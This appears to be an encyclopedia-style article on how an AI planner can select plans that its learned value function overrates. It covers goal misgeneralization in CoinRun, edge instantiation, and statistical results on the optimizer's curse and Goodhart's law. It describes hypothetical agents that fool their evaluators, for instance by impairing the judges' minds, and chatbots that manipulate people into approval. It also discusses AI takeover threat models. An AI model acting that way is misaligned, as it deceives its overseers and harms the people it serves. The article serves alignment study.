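# Optimization against an agent's own learned values

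## Learned values, planners and two ways a goal can go wrong

Optimization against an agent's own learned values is a possible failure of artificial agents that plan. Such an agent considers many plans, scores each one and carries out the plan with the highest score. When the agent learns how to score plans through training, some scores will be wrong, and a plan can get the highest score because of such an error. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argue that better planning makes this failure worse because a better planner finds more of the plans with wrong scores. Critics doubt that capable agents would choose plans this way at all. The dispute draws on two related ideas, goal misgeneralization and edge instantiation.

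### An agent that makes diamonds

The agent discussed here has a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action. It also has a learned value function, which guides its choices by scoring states, plans or outcomes. Its planner generates candidate plans and selects among them by their scores.

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is a real agent with all of these parts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it chooses a move. One function turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. From each hidden state, the program estimates a value (in a board game, roughly who will win) and a short list of moves worth trying. It uses these functions to search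 many imagined lines of play, then picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. MuZero had to learn its own model of the game, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero searched with a perfect simulator of the rules, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

A planner's search budget is the number of candidates it considers, or the amount of computation it uses, before it chooses. MuZero used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

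Board games are a poor setting for discussing values, though, because winning is so easy to specify. The example here is an agent trained to produce diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed the original puzzle of how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond is a useful example because nobody need argue over what counts. *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

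Yudkowsky's puzzle takes that definition as given. A trained agent has to pick up the idea of diamond from experience, as in Alex Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which imagines trainers rewarding a robot when it goes near diamonds. The essay names some wrong lessons the robot might learn, such as "go to gems" or "go to shiny objects". (Real programs have learned to find diamonds, but in the video game Minecraft, as Scientific American has reported.)

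Suppose the diamond agent has learned something a little too close to "shiny objects", and its planner comes up with the plans below. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Intended value (grams of diamond) | Learned score | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig out a known seam | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Run a high-pressure press for a week | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| Cut glass into brilliants and light them well | 0 | 90 | +90 |

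Intended value is how good a plan or outcome is by the standard the designers meant the agent to learn. Value error is the learned score minus the intended value, so every learned score is the sum of the two. If the planner stops after the first two rows, it runs the press, which is acceptable to the designers, but if it also evaluates the third row, it cuts glass.

### Reward, reward model and value function

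People often confuse three things that are relevant to what such an agent learns to value. One is the reward signal, the number that the training procedure gives out, such as 1 whenever the robot comes within a metre of a diamond. This signal shapes the agent during training and can stop afterwards.

A reward model is a separate network, trained on human or other judgments to score outputs. Developers use it to train or filter another model. With chatbots, people typically compare two answers to the same question, and the network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils its job down to the question "How good is this whole answer?" For a value function he gives a different one: "How much reward remains from here?" In symbols, the value of a state *s* at time *t* is

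V(*s*) = E[*r*(*t*) + γ*r*(*t*+1) + γ²*r*(*t*+2) + …]

where E means the average over what might happen next, the *r*s are rewards and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The targets also come from different places. A reward model learns from a fixed stock of comparisons, while a value function usually learns from the agent's own recent behaviour, so that its targets shift as the agent changes.

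In the alignment argument, "value function" is used more loosely to mean whatever part of the trained agent does the scoring, even if it does not estimate future reward. Reward-model overoptimization is a separate failure in which the faulty scorer, a reward model, is outside the agent. A system optimizes so hard for the reward model's score that true quality falls while the score rises.

Mixing up reward and value can do real damage. A theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) concerns people who compare two single steps from the same starting state and judge each by how good a position it leads to. A reward model that fits their comparisons perfectly will satisfy

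*r̂*(*s*) − *r̂*(*s′*) = V\*(*s*) − V\*(*s′*)

where *s* and *s′* are the two states reached, *r̂* is the learned reward and V\* is the value of a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The network was supposed to learn reward, and it has learned value. Someone who prefers the step that picks up a drill, because drills lead to diamonds, thereby teaches the reward model that a drill is worth having for its own sake.

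Many trained systems have no separate value function. They are policies, networks that go straight from a situation to an action. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and judges each answer by comparing its score with the group's. This removes the need for a value network, which is usually about as big as the policy. Some developers do train a value network alongside a language model, but Lambert describes it as a baseline used during training, and the finished model can answer questions without it. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still performed well on Atari games when it chose moves from its policy network alone, without search.

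For a pure policy, "learned values" may be just a way to describe behaviour. The worry about planners applies to such a policy only if something inside the network generates and scores options.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training signal was correct. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, must dodge monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin.

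Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right end. They then tested it on new levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent jumped the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident. The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels, and the failure became rarer as that percentage rose.

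In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the test on 50,000 levels and found that the trained agent got the coin, apparently by accident, in 59.13 per cent of them. A baseline script that only moves right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point gap could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their own agent received one bit of human guidance on which of two candidate goals was right, then trained further on the new levels, and got the coin in 71.70 per cent.

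Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. An agent that was looking for the coin should have done worse.

CoinRun also provides a rare example of a value function that learned the wrong thing. During training, a value function called the critic guided the policy. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues measured the critic's output on 950 images and found it much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, which shows that the policy and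 the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

CoinRun is good evidence that training can leave a value function with large errors, but it does not show whether planners would exploit them. The CoinRun agent does not plan with its value function and, at the wall, does not even act in line with it.

Shah and colleagues give a wider definition, which covers any learning system. In the new setting, the system must still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but behave in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. One of their cases involves no reinforcement learning. A language model saw ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the computer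 always asked for the missing values first. When given problems with no unknowns, the model asked redundant questions like "What's 6?"

Another of their examples does contain a scorer and a selector. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, though it flew at night and cost more than at least one alternative. The assistant scores flights with three weights, for cost, stops and night travel. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights, fit both bookings equally well. If the assistant learns those instead, it books the highest-scoring flight on the next list, which is the one Alice likes least. The training data were correct but did not contain enough information to tell the two sets of weights apart.

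### Edge instantiation

Edge instantiation concerns the maximum of a utility function (a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes) more than the training data. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky hypothesizes that most utility functions people might "formalize or teach" will have their maximum at an edge of the solution space, at what looks to people like a weird extreme.

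Yudkowsky's example comes from Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that the result would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. Smaller faces take up less space, so an agent that maximizes the number of faces makes each one as small as possible. Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

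Yudkowsky claims that optimization systematically picks out the freakish members of the large class of things that pass for smiles. This is a stronger claim than that "smile" is ambiguous, since ambiguity alone would give a random member of the class, which might be harmless. The problem may also appear late, because a weak agent might be able to produce smiles only by making people happy, and would look well behaved until it gained other options.

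In theory, a crisp definition of diamond prevents edge instantiation in Yudkowsky's own puzzle, because the highest-scoring outcome is then a great deal of diamond. That protection is lost if a learned score replaces the definition. The glass plan in the table is an adversarial input to a learned value, which is an input that the learned value function scores far above the input's intended value. The label applies regardless of who or what produced the input, so it covers inputs from the agent's own planner as well as those from an attacker.

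The 90 that the diamond agent gives to glass is an error by the designers' standard, but nothing inside the agent need contradict it. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they use to build the system. Intended value follows the ideal objective. In CoinRun the two objectives agree, because the game rewards only reaching the coin, so the critic's high value for a bare wall is wrong by both. If Hibbard's programmers had instead written "number of smiles" into the agent as its objective, a molecular smiley's score would be correct by the design objective and wrong only by the ideal one.

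Goal misgeneralization and edge instantiation look quite different in their standard examples. The CoinRun agent goes wrong because the coin has moved, with no more search than it used in training. The smile agent goes wrong because it can reach more of the space of solutions, and it would do so even if its objective were a formula rather than learned. The diamond agent shows both failures. It competently pursues shiny things although its reward signal rewarded only diamonds, which is goal misgeneralization, and it does so through a top-scoring plan that its designers would reject, which is edge instantiation. One proposal is that both terms describe the same failure, in which a planner finds adversarial inputs to its own learned values.

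## The argument that planning seeks out errors in the agent's own values

That proposal depends on an argument about what a planner does with imperfect scores. The argument has six premises:

1. The learned value function has errors.
2. Some of these errors are large overestimates.
3. The planner can reach the inputs where the overestimates lie.
4. The planner selects plans by their scores.
5. Nothing else rejects the overvalued plans.
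6. Acting on those plans does serious harm.

If the first five premises are true, the agent carries out a plan that its values overrate. The last premise is needed to make this a safety problem, because some overrated plans do little harm. For example, an agent that values diamonds might only waste an afternoon on glass.

The easiest premise to grant is that a learned function contains errors, even if it has passed every test. Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random samples. Yet most axes of the network's boundary between the spheres were the wrong length, so some points on the spheres must have been on the wrong side of it.

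The errors also have to be overestimates, because a planner simply passes over a plan that scores too low. And they have to be large enough to win. Write *U*(*p*) for the intended value of a plan *p* and *e*(*p*) for its value error. A bad plan *b* then beats a good plan *g* only if

*e*(*b*) − *e*(*g*) > *U*(*g*) − *U*(*b*)

For the diamond agent's glass and press plans, the left side is 90 − (−3) = 93 and the right side is 30 − 0 = 30, so the agent chooses the glass plan. If it had overrated glass by only 20, it would have chosen the press plan, and the error would not have affected its behaviour.

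Whether the planner can reach an overvalued plan depends partly on how much it searches and where its candidate plans come from. It also depends on the agent's circumstances, since an agent without a furnace can't melt glass, however highly it scores the result.

Not all designs select by score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* ranks imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations, among the methods least prone to this kind of failure. An imitator is trained only to match the demonstrations, and the closest it comes to gaming a score is fitting them too exactly. The drawback is that imitators perform at about human level at best.

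The argument's premise that nothing else rejects the plan excludes rejection by human overseers, separate safety checks, rules against certain actions, and the agent's own doubts. Designers could add a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any plan that looks suspicious. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that such a filter becomes part of the scoring rule, so the designers still have to write a rule that scores every plan correctly. His argument works when the planner searches for plans that pass the filter. It is weaker against an independent check that the planner never optimizes against, because a plan that exploits an error in the value function would pass that check only by coincidence.

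### A tree search with no malicious part

In February 2023 a user of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment, asked why the safety properties of a powerful AI should have to withstand an adversary. A public chatbot has adversaries because some of its users try to break it. But the user reasoned that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a huge mistake somewhere else. Another user replied that the adversary is the agent's own planner, and described a design much like MuZero's. In that design, a Monte Carlo tree search uses a world model, an action network that proposes actions and a value network that scores predicted states. The search builds a tree of predicted futures, with the agent's present situation at the root and possible actions as branches.

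Suppose the diamond agent works this way. Its action network proposes digging, starting the press and melting some glass, and its world model predicts where each would lead. The model accurately predicts that melting glass would lead to a room full of cut glass under bright lamps, with no diamonds in it. The value network gives that room a 90. The search passes this score back to the first action on the branch, melting glass, and so spends more of its remaining simulations on futures that begin with that action. Some of these futures have more glass or better lamps and score even higher. When the simulations run out, the agent starts melting glass.

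The agent's world model predicts correctly, and its action network proposes actions that tend to score well. The value network gives wrong scores to states involving glass, but it only scores the states that the search supplies. The search pursues inflated scores as efficiently as accurate ones because it has no way to distinguish them. The result is much the same as a deliberate attacker would have achieved, even though no part of the agent is malicious.

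The LessWrong user distinguished this from self-deception. An agent that values having a million dollars could tamper with its own mind to believe it has them, but it won't choose to, because it judges the predicted future by its present values, and in that future it still doesn't have the money. But if training has left it valuing counterfeit notes as much as real ones, it will print them, and its own values will give it no reason to stop when its trainers object.

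The same user described, with made-up numbers, how the problem could survive training even if people mark the bad outcomes as bad. Suppose the search finds an overvalued outcome every 100 training steps, and human corrections take 50 steps to bring the value network into line. During those 50 steps, training strengthens whatever in the action network proposed the trick. The correction then changes only the value network, so nothing discourages the general habit of trying odd tricks, and the next trick strengthens it again. After training, the agent meets new situations with the habit intact and with corrections only for the tricks it could try during training. This is a guess that no experiment supports. Another participant expected the habit to fade, because ordinary diamond-making would earn reward much more steadily.

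### Weird squiggles and Soviet nails

Yudkowsky had argued for the premise about errors in 2018, in a comment on a summary of the research agenda of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. As Yudkowsky understood him, Christiano thought that existing machine learning methods, given far more computing power, could learn something as subtle as an AI's willingness to accept correction. These methods train a network by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters step by step to reduce its errors on the training data.

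*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts that Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function. These are inputs outside the training data that look typical of it, but for which the function's output differs from what people meant by their labels. His evidence was adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for people to notice that make a classifier confidently wrong. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He would have recommended giving $1 billion to Ian Goodfellow, who worked on adversarial examples, if Goodfellow said he could use it, but he did not expect a competitive fix before someone tried to build human-level AI. Christiano guessed that larger networks, more data and training on adversarial examples would probably be enough.

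Yudkowsky's comment is mainly about what a learned function contains. He says that a powerful intelligence could find the squiggles, but not why it would look for them. Davis supplies the reason when he writes that a function that recognizes good actions may be right almost every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones.

John Wentworth made the search central in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which starts from a story about a Soviet nail factory. The planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, and it turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it made lumps of steel. This is Goodhart's law: a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimize for it. (The factory is an imperfect model of a planner, since its managers presumably knew what nails were for.)

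Wentworth applies the law to an AI that learns from human labels of "good" and "bad", and finds two ways it can go wrong. First, people sometimes label bad things as good, so an AI that optimizes for the labels will produce things that merely look good. Second, even if every label were perfect, the AI may learn a goal that only roughly matches the labels, and then optimize for that goal where the two differ. This second case is goal misgeneralization with a strong optimizer added. Wentworth says that in both cases the mismatch is not obviously a serious problem until there is optimization pressure.

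Wentworth doesn't think failure is inevitable. Suppose engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If they ensure only that the radio noise has zero correlation with the signals, an attacker may still recover something from more complicated statistics. If they achieve zero mutual information, the noise reveals nothing about the signals, however clever the attacker is. Wentworth wants definitions of that quality for the concepts that matter in alignment. A value function built on one would have no large overestimates to find, so the argument's second premise would be false.

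### Maximizing over all plans

Turner's 2022 argument concerns an idealized agent that considers every possible plan, predicts the effects of each and carries out the one with the highest score. A large enough set of plans will include some that the agent's evaluator scores too highly. Considering more plans can therefore lead the agent to a worse choice, even though it can ignore any plan that scores no better than the ones it already has. The number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ plans.

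Turner tries several evaluators for a diamond-making agent. One is a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years and then write down how many diamonds it will yield. One of the possible plans is a sequence of actions that impairs the judges' minds and makes them write down an enormous number. Another evaluator is a simple formula that counts diamond crystals a century from now. A plan could score well by having many diamonds present at exactly that time, or by exploiting mistakes in the world model's forecast. A humanlike concept of diamond doesn't help either, because the winning plan then produces whatever objects activate that concept most, which may not be diamonds.

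These are arguments that a fooling plan probably exists, but Turner doesn't construct one. An agent that considers every plan would choose a fooling plan if one exists and outscores all the honest ones. For an agent that considers only a few hundred plans, someone would also have to show that a fooling plan is likely to be among them.

Turner points out that the problem also arises with simple goals. He expects a superintelligent planner to exploit a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry just as it would exploit a grader for human values. He takes this as a sign that the fault is in the agent's design, and he believes real agents can avoid it.

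### What a learned preference favours most

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their case depends more on what happens to ordinary preferences when new options appear than on exotic plans that trick an evaluator.

Their favourite analogy is taste. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, explains that evolution could not easily give early animals a concept of nutrition, but it could make sugar taste good. That worked while sweet food was usually nourishing. Then people invented new foods, and now the tastiest things available are unhealthy. *IABIED Book Review* cites the book's example of sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference in the training environment turned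 into a big one after "a technological upgrade".

They think gradient descent works in a similar way, reinforcing whatever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour. They also say a chatbot's training data don't clearly distinguish helping people from getting them to say it helped. A chatbot that learned the second goal could look fine for a long time. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they predict that trained friendliness will probably not last once an AI invents technology and "creates new options for itself".

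Junk food is good evidence that new options can expose a gap between a preference and what it once tracked, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Companies developed products like the Oreo over many years; no single eater found it by searching through all possible foods. People also turn junk food down, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat. So something besides taste sometimes leads people to reject the option that taste scores highest.

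The book's larger claim is about what "a sufficiently alien intelligence would most prefer". In another supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares about symmetry. Although humans are fairly symmetrical, the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical instead of keeping them. Even if it prized a kind of symmetry that only humans have, it could do better than keeping the people alive today by cloning the most symmetrical one and storing the copies using few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to farmers who wanted eggs and meat and ended up with crowded sheds and chickens too heavy to walk.

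The premise about harm rests on the claim that an overvalued plan becomes dangerous if it uses resources that people need and the agent has the power to take them. Neither condition follows from a value error alone.

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restates the book's case in general terms: AIs will have motivations that aren't exactly right, what such AIs most want is a world that is nearly worthless to humans, and superintelligent ones will be able to get it. He accepts that optimizing hard enough for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a worthless world, but he disputes that a safe AI needs such goals. It could instead reject certain actions, such as lying, because of what they are, without adding up their long-run consequences. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that seizing power would have almost no downside for the AI, so that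 even a slight preference for the results would lead it to do so. If people can close off most routes to power, the AI's reluctance to use the remaining ones, or its aversion to failing, might outweigh that preference.

Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier that is reliable enough for practical use even though it still has adversarial examples. The comparison is reassuring only as long as nothing searches for the images that fool the classifier. He concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results tenaciously, and that this pursuit will then conflict with the restraints.

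### Why a better planner could be worse

A more capable planner should find better honest plans, but it can still choose a worse plan, as the diamond agent shows. When its planner considers only the seam, the chosen plan has a learned score of 11 and an intended value of 10. Adding the press raises these to 27 and 30. Adding the glass as well raises the learned score to 90 but lowers the intended value to 0. Intended value can fall like this even though, with a fixed value function, the learned score of the chosen plan never falls as candidates are added, because the earlier candidates remain available. How often real cases look like this depends on how the errors are distributed.

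An agent can also become more capable without a larger search budget. A better world model lets it predict the results of elaborate plans in unfamiliar settings, where its value function has had the least training. Better technology makes more of those plans possible. So the diamond agent, like Yudkowsky's smile agent, may look well behaved until it can find and carry out those plans.

One reply is that the value function could improve along with the planner. Turner considers a version in which designers make the proposer of plans and the grader smarter together. When the proposer knows how the grader works and tailors plans to it, he doubts the common claim that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He suspects that even a human-level grader would lose to a human-level proposer that did this. His objection applies better to an agent that reasons about its own evaluator than to plain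 tree search, which uses only the value network's scores and doesn't model how the network produces them.

### Learned goals and hand-written ones

Older discussions of edge instantiation often imagined a programmer who writes down a goal and leaves something out. Learning from data seems to help prevent omissions. Davis cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic faces, and adds that they don't forget nostrils, though a programmer writing a face-drawing routine by hand might. But the argument about planners doesn't depend on where the errors come from. The planner compares plans only by their scores, and a network can overrate a plan unlike any it has seen, just as a formula with a missing term can overrate a plan.

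Designers can keep correcting a learned function, which is an advantage over a fixed formula. Learned functions also have a weakness that comes from how they are trained. Gradient descent works because a neural network is differentiable, which means that calculus gives the effect of a tiny change in any parameter. The same calculus gives the effect of a tiny change in the input. In symbols, the two procedures are

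θ ← θ − η∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*  and  *x* ← *x* + η∇<sub>x</sub>*V̂*(*x*)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, *L* for its error on the training data, *x* for an input, *V̂*(*x*) for its learned score and η for a small step size. The left-hand procedure trains the network. The right-hand one leaves the network alone and changes the input until it scores higher. People who attack image classifiers use a version of it on pixels, and a planner whose plans are lists of numbers, such as the forces for a robot's motors, could use it on plans. Such a planner would not have to stumble on an overestimate by trying plans at random, because the slope of the value function can lead it there.

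## What the mathematics of selection shows

The diamond agent chose among three plans, one of which had an enormous error in its score. If a planner instead chooses among thousands of plans whose scores are all slightly wrong, the plan it picks will usually be worth less than its score, but more search can still lead it to a better plan.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a learned value function's error averages zero for each plan, the plan with the highest score will tend to be worse than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing for decision analysts, who rank options by estimated value much as a planner does.

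The proof is short. Write *S*(*p*) for the learned score of a plan, so that *S*(*p*) = *U*(*p*) + *e*(*p*). Let *a* be the plan with the highest score and *b* the plan with the highest intended value. Then *S*(*a*) is at least *S*(*b*), and *U*(*a*) is at most *U*(*b*), so

*e*(*a*) = *S*(*a*) − *U*(*a*) ≥ *S*(*b*) − *U*(*b*) = *e*(*b*)

The intended values alone determine which plan is *b*, so its error, *e*(*b*), averages zero. The chosen plan's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever lead the planner to choose a plan worse than *b*.

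Smith and Winkler give an example with three options, each worth exactly zero, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks if the options differ in value. When their true values are spaced 1 apart, the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

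Now let intended values follow a standard normal distribution, and let value errors follow an independent normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Scores then have variance 1 + *s*², of which intended value contributes 1. So a plan with score *S* has an expected intended value of *S*/(1 + *s*²). If *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, the best score among *n* plans averages *m*(*n*)√(1 + *s*²). Multiplying the two gives

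expected intended value of the chosen plan = *m*(*n*)/√(1 + *s*²)

With *s* = 1, errors are as spread out as the values themselves, and the results are as follows.

| Plans considered | *m*(*n*) | Average score of chosen plan | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the winning score is error at every search budget, so the disappointment grows from 1.09 to 2.29 as the score rises. The intended value also grows, staying at about 71 per cent of *m*(*n*), which is what a planner with perfect scores would get. Larger errors reduce the benefit of search but don't reverse it. With *s* = 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a score of about 10 and an intended value of about 1, which is still better than a random plan.

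*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same relation for AI systems that try several changes and keep the one with the best measured result. It notes that animal and plant breeders have long used this formula, in which the true gain is the measured gain times the share of the variation that is real.

An agent that knows about the curse can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in alignment, suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means dividing each score by 1 + *s*². If the agent uses the same *s* for every score, this removes the disappointment but changes no decisions, because every score shrinks by the same factor. Decisions can change only if the agent knows that some scores are less reliable than others. If a glass plan scores 8 with *s* = 3 and a mining plan scores 5 with *s* = 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.8 and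 4, and the agent chooses the mining plan.

Some errors in a value function don't affect which plan it ranks highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A value function can therefore be very wrong about how good the plans are and still rank the best one first.

### Rare large errors

In the normal model, very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one plan in a million has an error so large that the plan scores higher than every ordinary plan, and that these overvalued plans have an intended value of zero. The other plans behave as in the table above. A planner that samples *n* plans at random draws at least one overvalued plan with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

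| Plans considered | Chance of meeting an overvalued plan | Average intended value of chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

An engineer who raised the search budget from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000 would see the agent improve each time. Another hundredfold increase, to 10 million, would erase all the gains from searching. If the overvalued plans were harmful rather than useless, the result at that budget would be negative.

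Random testing is a weak defence here. A test on 10,000 random plans would miss the overvalued ones 99 times out of 100. The network that classified 10 million random points on two spheres made no mistakes, but that result shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is below about 3 in 10 million. Good average accuracy isn't enough either, because optimizing moves the choice towards options the model overvalues. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple model of treatment choice in which a generally accurate estimate predicts at least half of the best possible outcome, but the chosen treatment achieves none of it.

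When learned rewards are close, an option does not have to be hugely overvalued to be chosen over a better one. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a system has two common outputs. One has a true acceptability of 0.9 and a learned reward of 0.62, and the other has an acceptability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. A third output appears 2 per cent of the time, with an acceptability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.64. Without selection, average acceptability is 0.74. Choosing the output with the highest reward from five samples raises the average to about 0.84, but choosing from 100 samples lowers it to about 0.47.

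A 2026 theorem shows how the same reversal can happen without any special class of freak errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a language model that writes *n* answers, from which a reward model picks one. Right answers get higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, right answers tend to win at first. Wrong ones eventually take over, at roughly

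*n*\* = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²]

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. The formula is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose right answers average 2 points more, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, *n*\* is about 3,000. At 2 it is about 7, and at 1.25 it is about 80 trillion. If the spreads are equal, wrong answers never take over. So two value functions that look much alike in ordinary use could fail at completely different search budgets, or one of them might never fail in practice.

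### Heavy tails and errors that depend on value

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Suppose the chance that a plan's error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³. Searching a million plans instead of 1,000 then typically raises the largest error from about 10 to about 100, but it raises the highest intended value only from about 3.2 to 4.9 if intended values follow a standard normal distribution.

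Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. They model optimization as picking at random among options that score at least *t*, and then raising *t*. Their theorem assumes that

- error and intended value are independent;
- intended value has a finite mean;
- error is subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed;
- large intended values are rarer than large errors by a wide enough margin (for some *p* > 1, *t*ᵖ times the chance that *U* exceeds *t*, divided by the chance that *e* does, goes to zero).

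Under these assumptions, the expected intended value of the selected options falls back to the average over all options. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, which is only that a hard search does no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected intended value instead grows without bound if intended value has no upper limit and the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, as normal errors do.

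Whether intended values and errors are independent matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Suppose values and errors are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If they are independent, the highest-rated of 1,000 plans has an expected intended value of +1.45. If their correlation is −0.8, so that worse plans tend to be overrated more, it is −1.45. More search then lowers the expected intended value of the chosen plan, even though neither distribution has heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this can't happen in the normal model as long as intended values vary more than errors do.

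That example is less worrying than it looks. In a jointly normal model, expected value is a linear function of score, with the same slope for top scores as for middling ones. A value function that harmed its agent in this way would also rank ordinary plans in the wrong order, and its designers would notice. The argument about planners concerns a function that is accurate on ordinary plans but wrong about the highest-scoring ones, which requires a nonlinear relation.

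Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error in a plan's score depends on the plan's intended value. Intended value follows a standard normal distribution. Plans with values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans are scored without error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of value. But a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a lucky error, because excellent plans are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the expected value of a plan approaches 0 as its score rises. The limit should be 1, the top of the noisy range, because better plans within that range need less luck to reach a high score. With either limit, the benefit of search stops growing, whereas with independent errors it would keep growing.

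Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the worst options have the largest errors. Selecting for the score in this case drives the goal to its minimum.

### Kinds of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds, two of which correspond roughly to these results. One is regressional Goodhart, which includes the optimizer's curse with normal errors. *Embedded Agency* illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest player is probably not the best, but is still likely to be better than average.

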